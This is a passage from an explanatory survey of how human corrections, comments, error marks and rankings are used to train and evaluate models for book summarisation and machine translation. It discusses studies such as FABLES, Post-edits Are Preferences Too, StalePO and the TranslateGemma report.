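Some errors make a summary contradict itself. Finn, the narrator of the novel *In an Instant*, died in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one machine summary, her friend Mo dies in the crash, then notices her mother at a wedding. A labeller can see that such a summary is wrong, but needs the book to identify the error. Wu and colleagues found that labellers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent, so their judgements became less reliable at the stages where errors had accumulated. The researchers considered letting labellers consult the book, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and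 the change would have complicated the labellers' task.

The final summaries often read like lists of events, probably in part because the book was divided. If resentment builds up through small details in many chapters, each detail may be too minor to include in the summary of its passage, and the model can't restore it when merging the summaries. A clue in a mystery can disappear in the same way, because its importance becomes clear only later. Wu and colleagues asked labellers to favour summaries that described larger themes, especially at the later stages. More training at those stages might have helped, but the researchers found it difficult in practice.

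### Giving reviewers a list of possible faults

A model can also help reviewers by criticising a summary before they judge it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries that answered a question about a text, such as where a story was set. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. The researchers trained a model on people's written criticisms of the summaries.

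The texts in the main experiment were between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens long. For each question, the researchers used three summaries: one by the model, an honest one by a person, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers listed all the faults they could find, either unaided or with up to eight criticisms from the model. No labeller judged the same summary both with and without help.

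| | Without the model's criticisms | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which labellers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Overall, labellers with help listed about 50% more faults. Most of the extra faults were minor, and many concerned missing content. Labellers who see a list of criticisms may accept some that are wrong, so the deliberate flaws are the best evidence that the help worked. The people who wrote the misleading summaries knew which flaws they had hidden, and they also judged which criticisms were valid. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

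The model's criticisms saved labellers no time. Labellers accepted about as many of them as unaided labellers found by themselves, which implies that they added only about half as many of their own. The model may have found the same faults first, but the labellers may also have stopped looking, the same risk as when a machine suggests error spans in translations.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could detect flaws that it didn't describe. The model wrote two summaries for each question, and the researchers chose the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of the probability that each summary contained a flaw. The second used its written criticism of each summary, with people judging whether the criticism was valid and how serious the flaw was. Choosing by the probability estimates gave better summaries, so the estimates contained information missing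 from the criticisms. This gap was about the same for large and small models.

The model may have learned, for instance, that summaries in a certain labeller's style tend to be weak, so the missing information wasn't necessarily about specific faults. The gap also depended on the task. The written criticisms worked better than the probability estimates for adding numbers and answering multiple-choice questions about a text.

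People could complete the summary task unaided in about ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how useful such help would be with a book. Another option is to point reviewers to the evidence. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that finding the relevant passage was the slowest part of checking a summary's accuracy, so its researchers built a tool that suggests likely passages. This approach works best when a single passage is enough to confirm or refute a claim.

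### Hiring people who already knew the book

Reviewers who have already read a famous book would be easy to find, but the model may know the book too. Wu and colleagues changed the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, and their model still identified "you-know-who" as Voldemort. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The language models used as judges usually judged the summaries written from the text better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other classics, they often judged those written from memory better. Human readers might have disagreed.

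In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using recent books. They hired 14 people through Upwork and asked them which new books they had already read for pleasure. The final list had 26 books, nearly all from 2023 or 2024, averaging 121,000 tokens.

Five models summarised each book by merging summaries of its parts. The researchers took this method from *BooookScore* (2023), which found that it produced more coherent but sometimes less detailed summaries than repeatedly updating a single summary. GPT-4 then split each summary into separate claims. The readers labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave their reasons and any relevant quotations. They also commented on each summary as a whole.

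A reader earned $200 for judging the five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours. Judging all 3,158 claims cost $5,200, or about $40 per summary. For two books, the researchers found a second reader, who gave the same label as the first for 91% of 115 claims. Kappa was only 0.62, because two people who label most claims faithful will often agree by chance.

| Model | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions | Summaries criticised for the order of events |
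|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 85% | 50% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 65% | 62% |

Every claim was faithful in only four or five summaries (the paper gives both figures). Author biographies and acknowledgements at the back of the books misled every model except Claude 3 Opus. One summary described a story about the digital age, apparently because the last pages listed the author's social media accounts.

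Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% misdescribed a character's situation or a relationship, and 32% misdescribed an event. The rest concerned causes, characters' thoughts and feelings, or the book as a whole. Half of the claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. One example is the claim that Patricia Liu confronts June about a stolen manuscript. She never does, but no single quotation can prove it, so a tool that suggests passages would not settle such a claim.

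### Newer models

The summaries in that study date from February 2024, and developers have since replaced the models that wrote them. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine newer models summarise 150 older novels. The models, which included GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, can all read at least 500,000 tokens at once. A program matched each sentence of their summaries, and of Wikipedia's plot summaries, to the chapters it described. The models' summaries emphasised the ends of the novels more than Wikipedia's did.

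That difference is not necessarily a fault, and the matching program made mistakes. But Kim and colleagues' readers had made a similar complaint about models that read long stretches of a book at once. They said at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the ending. Wu and colleagues' model, which read only short passages, had tended to favour earlier material.

*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect errors in summaries of fiction between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. Half of its 600 test summaries contain errors, some naturally occurring and some inserted by other models. The researchers tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and describe the task as challenging for current systems. Two people checked about a third of the test summaries, with agreement of 0.90, but their task was easier than the models' because they could compare each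 faulty summary with a sound one.

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses 814 questions about 16 novels and automatically scores the summaries that models write in reply. Each question comes from a 4,000-token section, so the test covers the whole book with few resources but is less suited to themes that develop across many chapters.

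None of these evaluations had readers check current models' summaries claim by claim, so they provide no newer figure to compare with Claude 3 Opus's 91%.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

The case for dividing the work is that if every passage summary is right and every merge is faithful to its inputs, the final summary must be right too, so nobody would need to read the book to check the summary. Wu and colleagues' results partly support this. People who had read the books rated whole-book summaries higher when the model was trained by reinforcement learning on judgements of parts than when it was trained by imitation alone. A model trained only on opening passages and their first merge did about as well as one trained on every stage. The skill may have carried over to the rest of the book, or the judgements at later stages may have been too unreliable to improve the model further.

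However, improving a summary is easier than checking that it is faithful. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check 723 claims about seven books using different amounts of evidence. Its F1 score for identifying unfaithful claims was 0.25 with five passages that a search program selected, 0.26 with the readers' quotations, and 0.39 with the entire book. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.58 with the entire book. The quotations were often short and full of unexplained pronouns, so better extracts might have narrowed the gap. But some readers said the only proper citation for a claim about a book's style or themes would be the whole book.

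Checking claims also can't reveal what a summary leaves out. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had the same share of faithful claims, but readers criticised 65% of GPT-4's summaries for omissions and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's. A summary that described only a novel's last three chapters could pass every claim check.

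## Corrections and written comments as training data

Correcting a machine translation, called post-editing, produces a text that can be published, unlike scoring, comparing or marking errors. Translation agencies pay people to post-edit because clients want a usable text, and every finished job leaves both the machine's version and the translator's. Developers can train models on both. A reviewer can also write a comment on what is wrong and have a model do the rewriting.

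### One correction, three kinds of training data

Suppose the medicine leaflet says *Bewahren Sie die Tabletten im Kühlschrank und außer Reichweite von Kindern auf*. A system translates this as "Keep the tablets in the freezer and away from kids", and a translator changes it to "Keep the tablets in the fridge and away from children".

The usual measure of how much a translator changed is the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER). A program finds the smallest number of edits needed to turn the machine's version into the post-edit, and divides it by the number of words in the post-edit. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words. This translator replaced two words in a ten-word sentence, so the HTER is 2/10, or 0.2.

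The ordinary translation edit rate (TER) can use any reference, including one by a translator who never saw the machine's version. That translator might have written "Store the tablets in the fridge, out of the reach of children". Turning the machine's version into this 12-word sentence takes eight edits, so the TER is 0.67, although the machine's faults are the same. HTER reflects those faults better, but it depends on what the translator chose to change. It also counts all edits equally, so "freezer", which could lead a patient to ruin the medicine, adds 0.1, the same as "kids", which is only too informal. HTER also leaves out the time a translator spends checking a word that turns out to be right.

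The same correction can become training data in three forms.

| Form | Training example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning target | The German source with the corrected sentence | The right words in a complete sentence | Which words the machine got wrong |
| Preference pair | The corrected sentence, labelled better than the machine's | Evidence against the machine's version | How much better the correction is, and which change made it better |
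| Word labels | The machine's sentence, with "freezer" and "kids" labelled wrong and the other eight words right | Where the faults are | The right words, and any fault that isn't in a particular word, such as an omission |

Fine-tuning gives the eight unchanged words as much weight as the two new ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model, shifts the weight to the words from the first change onwards. The words before it are identical in both versions, so they cancel out. Later words count even if they are unchanged, such as "and away from", because the model gives them different probabilities after "fridge" than after "freezer". Word labels are the most precise, since training can make "freezer" less probable without also penalising "tablets".

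### Correcting errors or only marking them

People can also supply word labels directly, by clicking on the words they consider wrong. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared this method with full correction. Ten German speakers, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on English-to-German translations of TED talks. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked errors in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

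Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors, and 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. The researchers fine-tuned the translation system on just over 1,000 sentences of each kind. For the marked sentences, training made the unmarked words more probable and the marked words less probable. The table gives automatic scores against independent references. TER is an error rate, shown as a percentage, so lower is better.

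| Fine-tuned on | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| All the corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| All the markings | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 58.1 |

Collecting all the markings takes about as long as collecting a fifth of the corrections, so markings gave the larger gain for the same amount of time. Both gains were small, and the paper's conclusion that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort greatly overstates a fivefold saving in time.

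It's also uncertain how much the position of the marks mattered. When the researchers replaced each sentence's marks with a single number based on the share of words marked, BLEU fell only to 24.5. Random marks did worse, but each word had a 50% chance of being marked, so they may have differed from the human marks in number as well as position.

Three bilingual raters compared about 120 translations from each retrained system with those from the original system. They preferred the translation from the system retrained on corrections 49% of the time and the original translation 35% of the time. For the system retrained on markings, the figures were 43% and 36%. Kreutzer and colleagues stress that both retrained systems did at least as well as the original about 65% of the time. The margin of wins over losses was twice as large for corrections, but the sample is too small to show whether that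 difference is real.

Annotators also agreed more on how much of a sentence was wrong when they corrected it (alpha = 0.54) than when they marked its errors (alpha = 0.20). Given the choice, they marked 62% of sentences, mostly those with single wrong words, and corrected when words were missing or in the wrong order. Six of the ten still said they generally preferred correcting.

### Post-edits as preference pairs

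Companies usually discard the machine translation once they publish the post-edit. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), Berger, Exel and colleagues kept both and treated them as a preference pair, with the post-edit as the preferred version. People who choose between two finished translations often disagree, as students did when they judged translations of TED talks in 2018. A post-editor writes the new version to improve on the old one, so the researchers call these preferences reliable "by construction".

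They trained Tower Base, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 post-edited translations of Wikipedia text into German and 9,290 of Microsoft software text into Russian. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the two versions. For pairs whose label never varies, the researchers preferred a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap:

loss = (log [π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − log [π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)] − 1/(2β))²

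Here *y*₁ is the post-edit, *y*₂ is the machine's version, π is the model during training, and π₀ is the model before training. With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5. Training therefore stops widening the gap once the ratio of the post-edit's probability to that of the machine's version is about 148 times what it was at the start.

The table compares some of the methods on test data. The combined loss adds ordinary fine-tuning to IPO. The scores come from the learned metric xCOMET-XXL, used without references. The last two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the post-edit than to the machine's version.

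| | Score, German | Score, Russian | Post-edit more probable, German | Post-edit more probable, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's version | 94.47 | 91.35 | – | – |
| Human post-edit | 97.01 | 93.78 | – | – |
| Tower Base | 94.75 | 65.07 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuning on post-edits | 97.01 | 93.55 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO alone | 97.18 | 72.90 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then combined loss | 97.57 | 94.76 | 69.3% | 68.4% |

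Fine-tuning on the post-edits also made the machine's versions more probable, although the model never trained on them, because they are similar to the post-edits. In Russian, the machine's versions rose more in probability than the post-edits did. Adding the preference pairs corrected this. IPO alone did badly in Russian because Tower Base often translated its instructions instead of the source, and learning which of two sentences is better doesn't teach a model the task.

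The best model scored higher than the human post-edits, but no person judged its translations. Scores from a smaller version of xCOMET also determined when training stopped, which may have favoured models that suited the metric.

### What editors change and what they leave

In Berger and colleagues' Russian data, 57% of the training sentences had no edits. An untouched sentence may be a perfect translation or one that the editor only skimmed, and the data don't show which. An editor short of time has good reason to leave a clumsy but usable sentence alone, and fine-tuning then treats that sentence as an example to imitate.

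Editors can also change too much. Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators left 26% of sentences unmarked when marking errors, but left only three of 1,035 unchanged when correcting. In one talk, the system translated "It was a thick forest" as *Es war ein dicker Wald*, using a word for "thick" that doesn't suit a forest. The annotator fixed the word but also replaced *Es war* ("It was") with the wordier *Es handelte sich um*. A preference pair made from this edit penalizes *Es war*, which was correct.

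Errors in fluent text are easy to miss. One speaker mentioned a program called "cadnano", which the system's German translation changed to "Caboano". The sentence read well, and the annotator left the wrong name in, although the English was on the screen. A model fine-tuned on this post-edit learns the wrong name, and word labels derived from it mark "Caboano" as correct. The annotators saw one sentence at a time and were not allowed dictionaries, so translators in normal working conditions might catch more errors.

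Even careful editors tend to keep the machine's phrasing, and counting mistakes doesn't reveal this. *Post-editese* (2019) cites studies in which post-edited translations were about as good as translations from scratch, or better. Quality was usually judged by the number of mistakes. For a software manual, 63% of readers preferred the translation from scratch and 37% the post-edited one. In another comparison, 49% preferred a post-edited version and 42% the translation from scratch. The 49% were split almost evenly between light and full post-editing, so more thorough editing made little difference to readers' preferences.

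An editor who sees several machine translations is less tied to the wording of any one of them. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, studied a project in which two French speakers post-edited translations of 6,193 English segments from Wikipedia. For each segment they saw nine translations, five from language models and four from dedicated translation systems, and produced one final version, often borrowing from several. They also saw the systems' names and scores from COMETKiwi, a quality estimation model, which scores a translation without comparing it to a reference.

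The editors did not simply follow the COMETKiwi scores. DeepSeek-R1's translations ranked fifth on average but were by far the closest to the final text, with a TER of 12% compared with 26% to 33% for the others. The model names could still have influenced the editors, who may have started from DeepSeek-R1's version more often if they expected it to be good. TER favours the version they started from. Marmonier and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that TER remains meaningful because the editors borrowed from other versions.

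They used the data to test ways of predicting quality, not to train a translation model. A developer could turn each segment into as many as nine preference pairs and use the edit rate to estimate roughly how far each version fell short. The results also suggest caution about using COMETKiwi as a reward. Its ranking of segments agreed less with a reference-based metric's ranking for DeepSeek-R1 (tau 0.33) than for OPUS-MT, one of the weakest systems (0.53).

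### Old corrections for a newer model

Post-edits also go out of date. When a company replaces its translation system, it still has the corrections of the old system's output, but the new system may already translate better than the corrected versions. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tried to extract what was still useful in such data.

The researchers first measured how closely 24,220 Hindi post-edits followed the old system's output. The average TER was 0.43 against that output and 0.52 against the output of GPT-OSS 120B, the newer model. The post-edit was closer to the old system's output for 55% of segments and to the newer model's for 24%. This is strong evidence that editors kept the old wording, but the comparison assumes that both systems would be equally close to a translation written from scratch. The researchers had no such translations to check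 this, so part of the gap could have another cause.

The old post-edits were still better than the new model in some respects, especially in following the company's style guide, which asks for conversational Hindi. StalePO is a training method that uses the difference between the post-edit and the old output without imitating either:

loss = σ(*r*₁) − σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) + λ max(0, log [π₀(*y*₀ | *x*) / π(*y*₀ | *x*)])

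The rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂ measure how much more probable training has made the post-edit and the old output, as in DPO, with an added term for how far the model has drifted at each token. For the same gap of 2 between the rewards, the first two terms of the loss come to −0.15 if *r*₁ rises to 1 and *r*₂ falls to −1, but −0.61 if they fall to −1 and −3. Since a lower loss is better, training tends to make both versions less probable, especially the old output. The last term, weighted by λ, adds a penalty if the new model's own translation *y*₀ becomes less probable than before.

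Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the results on seven checks, including accuracy, style and terminology. The table shows the change in the share of Hindi segments that passed all seven, and BLEU scores computed against the post-edits.

| Training | Change in segments passing all checks | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuning on post-edits | +1.8 points | 45.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 points | 39.1 |
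| StalePO without the token-level term | +7.4 points | 41.0 |
| StalePO | +14.9 points | 36.4 |

BLEU ranked the most successful method last because it gives higher scores to output that resembles the old system's wording. A developer who scored new models with BLEU against old post-edits would have rejected the best one.

Professional translators checked 2,000 Hindi segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. The share that passed for style rose by 15.9 points and for fluency by 37.3, but the share that passed for accuracy fell by 3.5, mostly because the model left minor stretches untranslated. Amazon doesn't disclose the actual pass rates, so readers can't tell whether most segments now pass. For Turkish, where the researchers had not selected post-edits for style, the gain was 4.6 points, but no human evaluators checked it. Dhaipule and colleagues say their method is unsuitable when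 the post-edits are better than the model's output in every respect, because imitating them would then make more sense.

### Letting the model edit its own drafts

Post-editing can also guide training when no person corrects anything. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PEGRL*, had a model post-edit its own translations during reinforcement learning. For each source text, the procedure is as follows:

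1. The model writes eight translations.
2. It writes eight post-edits of each translation, 64 in all.
3. A program scores each post-edit by adding its COMETKiwi score to a measure of its overlap with a reference. A post-edit that changes nothing scores zero unless the translation was already very good.
4. The program compares each post-edit's score with the average for the same translation. It rewards each translation according to the average score of its post-edits.

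The group average serves as the baseline, as it did in the training on Bilibili subtitles. The average score of eight fresh translations of a sentence is an unreliable estimate of the model's usual score, because the translations can vary a lot. The average for eight post-edits of one translation is steadier because they share most of its wording. The variance of the scores is the variance between translations plus the average variance among the post-edits of each translation, and comparing post-edits of a single translation removes the first part. The researchers therefore gave the post-editing task eight times the weight of the translation task. This weighting biases the direction of training, but it worked better than equal weights in their tests.

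The researchers trained the small language model Qwen3-8B to translate English into Finnish. Its COMETKiwi score rose from 51.9 to 67.9, compared with 62.2 for a method that generated 72 translations per text but no post-edits. COMETKiwi was part of the reward, but scores on xCOMET, which was not part of it, showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 preferred the new method's version for 627 of 998 Finnish texts and the other method's for 361. The margin was narrower from Chinese into English, where the researchers used a much smaller model: GPT-5.2 preferred the new method's version for 517 texts and the other method's for 468.

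The main comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its model revises each translation before submitting it. In a smaller test, the model's unrevised drafts still scored higher than the other method's translations. No human judged any of the output, so the results show that practising post-editing helps a model raise its automatic scores, but they don't show whether readers would notice the improvement.

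### Turning a comment into a better summary

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had people write comments on summaries and left the rewriting to a model. They used 100 posts from the Reddit collection that OpenAI had used in 2020:

1. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarises a post.
2. A person writes a comment on the summary's faults.
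3. InstructGPT reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes 20 new summaries, called refinements.
4. A program keeps the refinement closest in meaning to the comment.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to produce the chosen refinements from the posts alone.

Choosing a summary because it resembles a comment can make sense, since these comments often described what a good summary would contain. In one post, a woman felt uneasy because her boyfriend had invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. According to the comment, the summary should mention that the couple hadn't yet discussed a future together, and that he had invited her partly because she couldn't be with her own mother. The chosen refinement mentioned the undiscussed future and her mother's absence, but didn't connect that absence to the invitation. Another refinement added that she should go, which was not in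 the comment.

Of the chosen refinements, 72% addressed at least one point in the comment, compared with 15% of the summaries the model rewrote without seeing the comments.

On 100 new posts, the model fine-tuned on refinements won 51% of comparisons with the posters' own summaries, counting ties as half a win. The standard error was 5 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 41% and 61%. GPT-3 without this training won 19%, but fine-tuning it on InstructGPT's first summaries, without any comments, raised this to 44%. In a direct comparison, the model trained on refinements beat the one trained on first summaries 57% of the time, again with a standard error of 5 points. Two of the researchers wrote the comments and one judged these comparisons, so the result needed an independent test.

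In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the work with 5,000 training posts and hired annotators, at a total cost of about $40,000. For each post, one annotator commented on the most important fault in one summary, compared two others, and wrote an ideal summary.

With these comments, choosing the refinement most similar to the comment no longer helped, beating a random choice only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that comments by many people were more varied than their own and described the ideal summary less often. They instead asked a language model whether each refinement incorporated the comment, using five wordings of the question and averaging the answers. This beat a random choice 56% of the time. Taking the longest refinement did so 65% of the time, which suggests that the evaluators' preference for detail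 influenced the results, as in OpenAI's experiment.

Fine-tuning on the refinements worked about as well as fine-tuning on the annotators' own summaries, or better. The best results came from combining comments with comparisons. The model trained on refinements wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on comparisons chose one. Evaluators preferred the chosen summary to an annotator's about 50.8% of the time. The figure in the first study was 51%, but the standard was higher this time, because the annotators' summaries had beaten the posters' own in 72% of comparisons.

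### Instructions for correcting facts

A comment can be vague about what to change. Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, collected more precise ones in a dataset called DeFacto. It contains 2,561 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by the model PEGASUS. Workers who had passed a test did the following for each summary:

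1. They decided whether the article supported everything in it.
2. If not, they recorded whether the summary misused information from the article, added information that wasn't there, or both.
3. They explained their decision and selected a sentence from the article as evidence.
4. If there was an error, they wrote an instruction for correcting it from a template, such as "remove" or "replace", and made the correction with as few changes as possible.

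They found errors in 71% of the summaries. One summary said that the BBC had denied faking a chase between an iguana and snakes in *Planet Earth II*. The article didn't name the series, so the worker's instruction was to remove the title. The chase did come from *Planet Earth II*, so removing the title made the summary more faithful to the article but less informative.

Agreement (alpha) among three workers who judged 100 summaries was 0.53 on whether a summary had any error, but only 0.19 on whether it misused information from the article. The workers' corrected summaries shared far more wording with one another than their explanations did. This is partly because the workers all started from the same machine-generated sentence and changed little of it.

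Liu and colleagues then trained a model to make the corrections. The table shows how its results varied with what it was given besides the article and the faulty summary. DAE is an automatic estimate of how well the article supports a summary.

| Summary | Similarity to the worker's correction (ROUGE-1) | Support from the article (DAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summary, uncorrected | 76.0 | 0.704 |
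| Corrected by the model with no feedback | 77.0 | 0.835 |
| With the worker's explanation | 81.8 | 0.899 |
| With the worker's instruction | 88.7 | 0.904 |
| With both | 89.2 | 0.911 |
| Worker's correction | 100 | 0.905 |

The explanation improved accuracy almost as much as the instruction did, although the resulting summaries were less similar to the worker's. A model that is given an explanation of the error can often fix it without being told how. However, these are automatic scores, and the DAE score doesn't fall when a correction removes something useful.

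This model needs a person to comment on every summary. The researchers therefore also trained a model to write the feedback before correcting the summary, and report that it did better than one trained to produce only the correction. *Personalized Abstractive Summarization by Tri-agent Generation Pipeline* (2023) later used DeFacto to train a separate model to write the instructions. Models trained on these corrections may learn to be cautious as well as accurate, because removing information was among the workers' most common changes, and their corrected summaries were shorter than PEGASUS's and copied more from the articles.

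## From marked errors to a reward: Google's TranslateGemma

Google released TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models, in January 2026. Programs rather than people scored its translations during training, but some of those programs had learned from people, including the professional translators who have marked errors in WMT's translations since 2020. In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues at Google (2026) describe how they turned the programs' scores into rewards and how other professional translators judged the results.

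### Predicting a reviewer's score

Developers usually build a learned metric by taking a language model trained on text in many languages and fine-tuning it on people's ratings of translations. COMET-22, one of the best-known metrics, is a version of the language model XLM-R fine-tuned on WMT's direct-assessment ratings, according to *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023).

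Google's MetricX also learns from professionals. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, describe the version that trained TranslateGemma, which has 13 billion parameters. They trained it in two stages:

1. It learned from direct-assessment ratings that WMT collected between 2015 and 2022. Most of the raters were not experts, but they covered nearly 50 language pairs. The researchers first adjusted the ratings for each person's strictness.
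2. It learned from MQM totals, which run from 0 for a perfect segment to 25 for the worst. Professionals had supplied these for only four language pairs: English into German, Russian and Chinese, and Chinese into English.

Training reduces the squared difference between MetricX's predicted score and the human score. The leaflet sentence about the freezer had 7.1 penalty points. If MetricX predicts 5.1, the squared difference is 4, and if it predicts 1.1, the squared difference is 36. Large differences therefore influence the training most.

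When the researchers trained the metric only on MQM totals in the second stage, it quickly got worse at ranking translations in other languages. They fixed this by mixing in one direct-assessment rating for every four MQM totals.

Ratings of real systems also contain few examples of some serious faults, so the researchers made their own examples. For instance, they cut words from the end of a translation or replaced the whole translation with a fluent sentence from elsewhere in the data. They then checked how often the metric scored a sound translation above a damaged one. The table shows results for a version of the metric that was given a reference translation.

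| Fault | Second stage with MQM totals only | With direct-assessment ratings and artificial faults added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 51% | 97% |
| Fluent but unrelated text | 81% | 99% |
| Missing text | 69% | 96% |
| Missing final punctuation | 84% | 82% |

Before this extra training, the metric did no better than guessing on empty translations. The improvement is large, but the researchers made the test faults in the same way as the training faults, so the test gives little evidence of how well the metric detects other kinds of faults.

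### Predicting the errors themselves

MetricX is trained on a segment's total score, such as 7.1 points, but not on the individual errors, such as "freezer", which accounts for five of those points. Fernandes and colleagues point out that most metrics trained on MQM data discard this information. Their alternative, AutoMQM, gives a language model a translation, its source and a few examples that professionals have marked. The model lists the errors with their categories and severities, and a program adds up the points, using roughly the same weights as Google's 2021 study.

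Listing errors also avoids a weakness of language models as raters. When the researchers asked Google's PaLM-2 models for a score from 0 to 100, the models nearly always gave one of a few numbers, such as 50, 90 or 95. One model never gave 79 until the researchers showed it a single example with that score, after which 79 became its most common score. AutoMQM produced a wider range of scores, closer to the professionals'. For the larger PaLM-2 model, given a reference translation, AutoMQM raised the correlation with professionals' scores for single segments from 0.40 to 0.43 for English to German and from 0.35 to 0.44 for Chinese to English. An earlier version of MetricX still did better, at 0.55 and 0.58.

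AutoMQM with PaLM-2 found over half of the words in major errors. A version of COMETKiwi that labels individual words found only 25% for German and 18% for Chinese to English, although its marks were more precise. The larger PaLM-2 model tended to mark too much, with error spans averaging about five words, compared with two for the professionals. Training on these marks will penalise the surplus words, which a person reading them can easily ignore.

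For TranslateGemma, Google fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, rather than only prompting it, on professionals' MQM marks from WMT's 2020 to 2023 data. These include the marks from Google's 2021 study, which Juraska and colleagues had left out of MetricX's training data because the metric did better without them. The TranslateGemma report doesn't cover how accurately the fine-tuned model finds errors.

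Such a figure would depend heavily on how it was calculated. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, argue that some widely used methods are unsuitable and recommend giving partial credit when a predicted span partly overlaps a human one. Even with that rule, the model Qwen3 235B came first when they pooled all the marks and tenth when they averaged separate scores.

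The human data have limits too. *xCOMET* (2023), which introduced the metric of that name, warns that MQM data often contain few major or critical errors. A metric can therefore agree well with professionals on typical translations even though its training data included few examples of such errors.

Google has since updated both programs. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a version of MetricX that predicts ESA scores as well as MQM scores, and an error detector that outputs the words around each error. The surrounding words show which occurrence is wrong when a word appears twice in a sentence and only one is an error.

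### Learning from rankings or remarks

A metric can also learn which of two translations is better. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, used the MQM data from Google's 2021 study to make about 60,000 pairs, each containing two translations of the same source. They left out pairs with equal scores. In each round of training:

1. A language model reads the source, a reference and both translations.
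2. It writes an analysis of their accuracy, fluency and completeness, then scores each translation from 0 to 100.
3. A program gives a reward of 1 if the scores put the translations in the same order as the professionals did, and 0 if they don't.
4. If the order is right, the program reduces the reward according to how far the scores are from the human ones.

The reduced reward is 1 − βψ, where β controls the size of the deduction and ψ grows with the distance. If both scores are off by 3 points, ψ is 0.18, and if both are off by 10 points, it is 1.5. Without the deduction, scores of 100 and 99 would earn the full reward for a pair that people scored 100 and 0.

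Ranking has an advantage over predicting totals because a translator's strictness doesn't affect the order of the versions they marked. The deduction reduces this advantage because it depends on the totals again.

The method depends on expert marking, because the scores that determine the right order are counts of the errors translators marked. Tan and colleagues describe it as needing no error annotations, but this is true only in the sense that the model isn't shown which words the translators marked.

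The Remedy-R paper reports that Remedy-R is competitive with the best numerical metrics, and that language models produced better translations when they revised their work using its analyses. GPT-4o-mini, rather than a person, checked whether the analyses were faithful. Remedy-R would probably be slow as a reward for training a translation model, since it has to write an analysis before every score.

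For most languages, nobody has the MQM marks to train either kind of metric. Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, collected cheaper annotations for English to Malayalam. Three annotators scored each of 5,000 translations from 0 to 100 and added a short remark, such as that the translation had missed "to travel AC and first class". The researchers trained small language models on the scores and remarks to estimate quality, and report that these did better than larger models. But the models' prompts also included the remarks, and a reward for new translations would have to work without them.

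### Choosing one translation from 128

TranslateGemma began with supervised fine-tuning, mostly on translations by another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team prepared the examples for each language pair as follows:

1. They sampled a million source texts of varied lengths from a collection of web pages.
2. Gemini translated each one twice, once choosing the most probable word at every step and once with some randomness.
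3. MetricX scored both translations without a reference. The team kept the sources for which the random version improved most on the other.
4. Gemini translated each remaining source 128 times, and MetricX picked the best version.
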